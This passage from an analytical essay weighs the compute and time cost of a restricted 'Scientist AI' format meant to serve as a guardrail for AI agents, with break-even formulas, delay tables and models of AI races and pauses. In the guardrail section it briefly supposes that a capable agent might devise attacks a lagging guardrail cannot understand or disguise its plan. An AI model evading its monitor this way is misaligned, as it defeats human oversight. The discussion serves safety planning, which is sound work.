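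The difference matters when conditions change. Newton's law tells us that if the sun had twice its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would complete its orbit in about 258 days. We couldn't read that off a table of our own planets' distances and periods. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks closer to the right mechanism did better after further training on new tasks that depend on it. Their experiment doesn't measure the gain, because it examines what a network has learned and doesn't compare the network with a written theory under new conditions. People supplied the correct theory in this case, and the theory that software found was wrong.

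Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) got a better result in an older experiment, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a system as objects that affect one another, and pushed the networks to represent those effects with few numbers. They then ran formula-search software on the networks' components. On problems with known answers, this recovered the correct equations, including force laws.

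They also applied the method to a detailed simulation of dark matter and obtained a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. The formulas they extracted predicted data from outside the training conditions better than the network did. Here a machine found the explicit theory, although people chose a network design that suited it. The comparison is unusually informative because the formulas came from the network, so extra data can't explain their advantage.

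This result and the nonsensical law of gravity suggest that the gain depends on how the system finds its theory. Accurate predictions in familiar conditions are not enough to show that the search has succeeded, so the tester has to check each domain separately.

### The break-even share

Whether a gain outside the training conditions makes up for a loss inside them depends on how often conditions shift. Let s be the share of questions that come from shifted conditions. On ordinary questions the restricted system loses the accuracy gap, and on shifted ones it wins the extrapolation gain. The two balance when

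(1 − s) × gap = s × gain

Solving for s gives

break-even share = gap / (gap + gain)

In the invented example, the gap is 0.04 nats. If the gain under shifted conditions is 0.30 nats, also an invented figure, the restricted system breaks even when 0.04 / 0.34, or about 12%, of users' questions come from those conditions. At 20%, it is better by 0.028 nats on average, and at 5% it is worse by 0.023.

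| Gain (nats, invented) | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.10 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 4% |

If the gain is zero or negative, no mix of questions puts the restricted system ahead. If the gain is measured on few blocks, the break-even share is very uncertain. For the 10 hospitals above, the two-standard-error range for the gain is 0.11 to 0.49 nats, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 8% to 27%.

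The test should have the same mix of slightly and very unfamiliar questions as actual use. Suppose the gain is 0.05 nats on slightly unfamiliar questions and 0.55 nats on very unfamiliar ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average gain of 0.30 nats. If 90% of the unfamiliar questions in actual use are only slightly unfamiliar, the average gain falls to 0.10 nats and the break-even share rises from 12% to 29%.

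Extreme conditions can be very rare. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 data, which cover 244,450 land locations at two times a day, heat records make up 0.09% of about 179 million cases. At that share, the gain would have to be about 1,100 times the gap to break even.

However, an average over all cases treats every error as equally important, even though missing a heatwave can lead to deaths. If errors in shifted conditions matter w times as much as others, the formula becomes gap / (gap + w × gain). With w = 5, the break-even share in the invented example falls from 12% to 2.6%. To lower it to 0.09%, w would have to be almost 150. Someone designing a guardrail against rare disasters might reasonably accept a weight that high, but a company that sells routine predictions probably wouldn't.

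### A rival can adopt the theory too

By the inclusion argument, the best unrestricted system does at least as well as the restricted one outside the training conditions too, because it can use the same theory. The restricted system therefore gains nothing over an ideal unrestricted one. To match the restricted system, a real unrestricted system would need a copy of the theory and a way to recognise when to use it.

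The rival may be able to get the theory easily, by copying it or running a similar search. Cranmer and colleagues started from an ordinary neural network, so developers who never accept a format rule can also use their method.

Weather forecasters already combine physics-based models with machine learning, and Messori and colleagues report that these hybrids deliver some of the largest and most consistent improvements. Most AI weather models also take their starting conditions from a system that combines observations with a physics-based model. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by training networks on simulated extremes, and they cite a network whose cyclone forecasts improved substantially when its training data included such storms. Training on simulated extremes is close to Bengio's plan for the inference machine, but it doesn't require the network to state its own theories.

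Combining methods can also improve the physics forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, the share of records hotter than all of its forecasts dropped from 39–45% to 9–16%. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records. The correction is a short formula, but it has six fitted constants for each location and lead time, or about 21 million in all, so it would exceed any of the caps on fitted numbers suggested earlier. Only the unrestricted developer could use it.

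Recognising when to switch is harder. Software can easily detect a temperature or dose outside the training range, but if someone turns on the garden sprinkler by hand and nobody records it, the morning's data look ordinary. A rival would need information about the intervention before it could choose the causal graph over the network.

Suppose the rival recognises some of the shifted questions and uses the explicit theory for those, with no mistakes on ordinary questions. The restricted system then keeps its gain only on the shifted questions that the rival fails to recognise:

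| Shifted questions the rival recognises | Remaining average gain (nats, invented) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.06 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.015 | 73% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

The objection is therefore largely right about capable rivals. A gain in extrapolation can still help the restricted developer while competitors neglect explicit theories or can't tell when they need them, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting advantage.

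A tester can add another comparator, an unrestricted system that receives the restricted system's theories and may use or ignore them. The restricted system's gain over the ordinary comparator shows how much its explicit theories are worth in new conditions, and its gain over the comparator given the theories shows how much of that value a competitor could not get by copying them.

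## How large a tax a developer could bear

Leading developers increase their compute so quickly that a compute multiplier of 32 may put the restricted system only a year or two behind. A delay is easier to judge than a multiplier, because people already accept AI systems that are some months behind the best ones.

### Turning the multiplier into a delay

Let T be the compute multiplier and g the factor by which a leading developer's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute combines chips with algorithms: a training method that halves the compute needed for some result counts the same as doubling the chips. With equal physical compute, the restricted system performs like an unrestricted one that has only 1/T as much. The comparator was at that level t years ago, where g^t = T. Taking logarithms gives

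delay = ln(T) / ln(g) years

Suppose physical compute grows 5-fold each year and better algorithms make it 3 times as productive each year, so that g is 15. A multiplier of 2 then delays the developer by about 3 months, and a multiplier of 10 by about 10 months. The multiplier of 32 in the invented example causes a delay of about 15 months. In the version of that example with a floor, the multiplier eventually reaches 518 and the delay reaches 28 months.

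The logarithm also shrinks measurement error. In the invented example, a test with 2,500 questions could put the multiplier anywhere from 8 to 98, but the corresponding delay would range only from 9 to 20 months.

The formula assumes that both developers have the same physical compute at every date and benefit equally from new algorithms. If the restricted developer has only a tenth of the chips, T must be replaced by 10T, which adds another 10 months. If a developer with a multiplier of 32 never adds chips and gains only from algorithms, at 3-fold a year, it needs more than three years to reach the comparator's present level, and the comparator will have advanced further in that time.

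The multiplier may also change with scale. At g = 15, effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level in about two and a half years. In the three invented versions of the error curve, the delay by then is still 15 months if the curves are parallel, 28 months if the restricted system's error has a floor, and 8 months if its curve is steeper.

### How fast effective compute grows

Estimates of growth in physical compute agree fairly well. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models. It also cites a 2024 study in which algorithms became 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g between 10 and 30.

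Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3-fold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about 6-fold, but the figure runs from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models the researchers use to relate compute to capability.
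- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, and gets about 60-fold.

The MIRI figure may not suit a developer who wants a system without goals, even one who is behind and trying to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Part of the speed it measures may come from training on the outputs of stronger models, and such a developer has reasons not to copy an agent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the recent growth of effective training compute directly, rather than by multiplication, at about 10-fold a year.

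The next table gives the delay in months for several values of g. The multipliers of 32 and 518 come from the invented example.

| Yearly growth g | T = 2 | T = 10 | T = 32 | T = 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (compute 5×, no algorithmic progress) | 5 | 17 | 26 | 47 |
| 7.5 (compute 2.5×, algorithms 3×) | 4 | 14 | 21 | 37 |
| 10 (compute 5×, algorithms 2×) | 4 | 12 | 18 | 33 |
| 15 (compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 3 | 10 | 15 | 28 |
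| 30 (compute 5×, algorithms 6×) | 2 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| 300 (compute 5×, algorithms 60×) | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

The second row describes a plausible future. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world has, which can't continue once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress might slow too. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of what looks like better algorithms comes from larger compute budgets. If so, the two factors in g aren't independent, and a slowdown in chips would lower both.

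These growth rates all come from general tests of language models, and forecasts of experiments may improve faster or slower. A developer can avoid relying on them by measuring the delay directly. It scores the restricted system and a series of unrestricted models with known release dates on the same questions, then finds the unrestricted model whose score matches the restricted system's. If that model came out 14 months ago, the delay is 14 months, whatever g is. This delay includes the effect of any difference in chips and tools, so it measures the developer's whole disadvantage and not only the part caused by the format.

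### Lags that users already accept

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how far behind a system can be and still find users. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. At g = 15, four months of growth is a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5.

The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These lags correspond to multipliers of roughly 4 to 5. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true lag is 8 months, the equivalent multiplier is about 6. Epoch's own figures allow for a somewhat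 longer lag, since they also put the average gap at 8 points on its capability index, and the frontier, which gains about 14 points a year, would normally take 7 months to gain that much.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now handle many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. This is an industry newsletter's judgement of what the models can do. Measured market shares would be better evidence of what users tolerate.

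Even with good market data, the comparison would make the restricted system look more competitive than it is. People choose open models partly because they are cheap. Epoch described R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, while a restricted system with a multiplier of 32 needs 32 times the training compute of an equally good rival. Users can also run an open model on their own machines, keep their data private and modify the model. A Scientist AI would have to attract users with readable theories instead, and nobody knows how much most customers would pay for those.

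The open-weight lag also reflects more than a difference in compute. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Open developers compensate for having fewer chips in ways the delay formula leaves out, and a restricted developer may be unable to use some of them.

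### A different limit for each use

How much delay a developer can tolerate depends on what the system is for. A company selling a general assistant needs to match its competitors' newest models, but a laboratory checking its own experiments doesn't. The limits in the next table are rough judgements, converted into multipliers at g = 15.

| Use | Delay it might bear | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
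| Guardrail for a current agent | 3 months | 2 |
| Tool for safety research | 20 months | 100 |
| Scientific adviser | 12 months | 15 |
| Full rival to frontier systems | Less than 1 month | 1.25 |

By these limits, the multiplier of 32 in the invented example would be acceptable only for safety research.

A guardrail needs to predict harm and little else, so it doesn't need good coverage of astronomy or materials science. But it has to keep up with the agent it checks. If an agent can devise an attack that the guardrail can't understand, the guardrail will underestimate the chance of harm. Open models are further behind in cyber capabilities than they are overall, which shows that a system's average lag can understate its lag on dangerous tasks. The developer should therefore measure the multiplier on questions about harm. Some lag may be tolerable because the guardrail only has to judge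 a plan the agent has already produced, although a capable agent might disguise the plan.

The guardrail also has to answer before every action. If an unrestricted guardrail adds 5% to the compute an agent uses (an invented figure), doubling the guardrail's compute adds another 5%, which most companies could accept. If each answer takes 32 times as much compute, the guardrail adds 160%, which is more than the agent itself uses. A developer can also hold the agent back until a good enough guardrail is ready, but then any delay to the guardrail delays the agent, and the company has to compete without it in the meantime.

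**Safety research.** The limit of 100 comes from Leike, who argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a performance tax matters much less when an AI system does alignment research, because the system isn't competing for customers. If the research for each new generation of AI cost 1% as much as developing that generation, a tax of 1,000% would raise the research cost to 11%, which a developer could pay. The invented multiplier of 32 would raise it to 32%, and a multiplier of 518 would raise it to more than five times the cost of developing the new system.

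Leike's tax is extra compute per answer, which a developer can pay for with money. The delay formula is for a developer who can't buy more compute and has to wait. The difference matters because Leike warns that time is still important in safety research, because if the research can't keep up with AI capabilities, someone has to slow them down. He adds that the argument fails if each generation's tax is much higher than the last, since the taxes then compound.

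**Scientific adviser.** Scientists can usually wait for an answer, and the answer is often cheap compared with the experiment. According to Epoch, frontier performance took about a year to reach consumer hardware, so some people already work with models that far behind. The larger loss comes from worse advice. In an invented example, a laboratory spends $1 million a year on experiments. An unrestricted adviser would save 20% of that and a restricted one 18%, so the restriction costs the laboratory $20,000 a year. If reading the restricted adviser's theory lets a chemist catch one bad assumption before a $50,000 trial, the laboratory is better off with that adviser.

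Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch between language models so easily. He points out that fewer people adopted OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards, than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. He notes that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

At g = 15, a multiplier of 1.1 is a delay of 13 days. Users of open models accept a lag of four months, which is hard to reconcile with 13 days unless price explains most of the difference. They pay less for somewhat worse performance, whereas Leike's customers would pay more for the same performance. A restricted system could be both more expensive and worse, so the limit in the table is closer to Leike's figure than to the open-weight lag.

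### Safety spending in a race

A company's limit also depends on what its competitors do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. For each developer,

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly the two outputs grow with compute. Safety here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless somebody causes a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

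Jensen and colleagues don't include a format rule, but one is simple to add. A multiplier of T makes each unit of compute spent on performance as effective as 1/T units. If two developers spend the same amount on performance and β is 0.5, as in the paper's main illustration, the restricted developer's chance of winning is 41% when T is 2, 24% when T is 10, 15% for the invented 32 and 4% for the invented 518. These figures leave out how the two would adjust their spending in response to each other, and any reduction in risk from the format, which would show up as a higher A or a lower θ.

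The model's first result is that, among identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and every developer buys four times as much compute for both safety and performance, a θ of 1.5 means the odds of safety fall by 29%, because the gain in performance does more harm than the extra safety work can offset. With a θ of 0.5, the odds rise by 41%. By Epoch's figures, chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so developers who face a high θ would become less safe over time even if none of them chose to neglect safety.

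The results on subsidies apply directly to public funding for a Scientist AI. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win the race and still do a great deal of safety work. A smaller subsidy to the less productive developer can make disaster more likely when safety conflicts strongly with performance, because it makes the race closer and both developers then do less safety work. By this reasoning, a modest grant to a restricted developer with a large multiplier could do harm.

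I don't think this conclusion applies well to LawZero, because that part of the model assumes the two developers are equally good at safety, whereas the format is meant to make safety cheaper. The developers in the model also value safety only because a disaster would harm them, and Jensen and colleagues say that a developer who cares purely about safety would respond differently to competition. Their results are patterns found by solving the model numerically at many test points, and they haven't been proven.

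How much developers need to spend on safety may change too. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, defines the required tax as spending on safety relative to spending on capabilities, and plots it against how capable the technology is. Weak systems need little safety work. At technological maturity, researchers already know how to build the technology safely, and the only remaining spending is on applying that knowledge. He expects the tax to peak in between. Coordination gets harder the higher the peak is, the more suddenly it arrives, the longer it lasts and the higher the tax stays afterwards, in rough order of importance.

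Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax for AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a multiplier measured on today's systems is of limited use, because the developer needs to know the multiplier at the peak. An explicit-theory format with a floor would impose its largest tax around the time readable theories matter most. The tools for searching and checking theories mostly have to be built once, but the system has to find new theories for every new problem, so some of the tax would never go away.

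### Who could pay

A developer that accepts the rule voluntarily has to take the extra compute from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from research on stronger models. Taking it from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from research delays everything a finished system would provide. In the paper's baseline scenario, taking it from customers loses less if they would get more than about 64% of the compute once that research ends. But according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and with that much going to research, slowing the research becomes the smaller loss. The paper's numbers are inputs to a scenario, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

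LawZero has no customers to charge, so it depends on donors and governments. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration that named work like LawZero's as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September the two governments committed up to C$300 million, about six times what LawZero had reportedly raised by August 2025 (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*).

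The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for frontier models, speed up scientific discovery and improve understanding of AI risks. These match the first three uses in the table above, where the limits are looser than for a full rival.

C$300 million is somewhat over US$200 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's spending on computing and data centres from July to September 2026, or around $110 million a day. The whole commitment would cover about two days. Even if LawZero spent all of it on compute in a single year, its budget would be roughly 1/190 of Anthropic's. At g = 15, that is a delay of 23 months before counting any loss from the format. Including the invented multiplier of 32 brings the delay to more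 than three years. The comparison is crude because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, but Anthropic's spending is also growing 4-fold a year while the grant is fixed.

**Regulation.** A government could instead require every company that deploys agents to run a guardrail with readable theories. Leike's warning about competitive markets applies when nobody enforces a common alignment standard. If this requirement were enforced, no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying. Foreign developers would still have an advantage, and Jensen and colleagues note that this gives governments a reason to regulate too little. The largest firms would also find it easier to meet a requirement that takes a lot of compute. Some critics of recent proposals to slow AI development already warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

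**An agreed slowdown.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to pace the frontier, or develop AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

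Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace themselves to safety research (invented figures). Both are then better off pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year, but they may still race. When the risk is low, both race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Mutual racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

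If a slowdown reduces everyone's growth equally, the multiplier stays the same and the restricted developer's delay gets longer. With g at 3.9, the square root of 15, the invented multiplier of 32 means a delay of 31 months instead of 15. The slowdown would still give LawZero more time to finish its methods, but it closes the gap only if restricted systems are allowed to keep growing while unrestricted ones wait.

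If the restricted developer keeps growing at g = 15, others would have to wait 15 months for it to make up a multiplier of 32. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long two rival countries could sustain a pause. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that breaks the agreement could pull ahead, and the less time the other would have to respond. In his example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much.

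On those figures, a pause could just cover the 15 months. But a pause in frontier research might also slow the algorithmic progress that the restricted developer relies on. If the developer had only the growth in chips, which Gan sets at 4-fold a year, making up a multiplier of 32 would take 30 months. The pause would then last long enough only with the cheaper monitoring. His example rests on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so it can't be used to predict how long a real agreement would last. The agreement would also have to let restricted systems keep training, and inspectors would have to be able to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

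### The objection that it will arrive too late

A Scientist AI could meet every limit above and still be useless if dangerous agents arrive first. The delay formula counts only the loss from the format, but a new design has other delays. Suppose LawZero needs another 12 months to turn its mathematics into a working training method (an invented figure). Adding 23 months for the shortage of compute and 15 for the format, based on the invented multiplier, gives a total delay of 50 months. Even if the format caused no loss, 35 months would remain. More money couldn't quickly remove all of that delay, since gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

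A given lag could also become more dangerous as progress speeds up. In the scenario Gan uses, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and the second half of that improvement takes only the last three. When the leader finished, a system 15 months behind would be where the leader was in month 3. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the risk of catastrophe in those last three months, when a guardrail 15 months behind would be badly outmatched. Faster growth shortens the delay in months, as the table of growth rates shows, but only if the restricted developer shares in it, and a company whose AI is speeding up its own research has little reason to give the results away.

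LawZero doesn't have to start from nothing, because it plans to fine-tune existing open-weight models, which would let it build on compute that others have already paid for. Those models are only months behind the frontier. A guardrail built this way would lack the mathematical guarantees, but it could still express its theories as programs and use the inherited network to find them and work out their consequences. It could be ready much sooner, but it would need thorough leakage tests, because the inherited network would contain a great deal of knowledge that isn't in the theories.

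People disagree about whether months or years remain, and measuring the tax can't settle that. If time is short, a developer would do better to build a narrow guardrail with a loose cap on fitted numbers than to wait for a general scientist AI with a strict cap.
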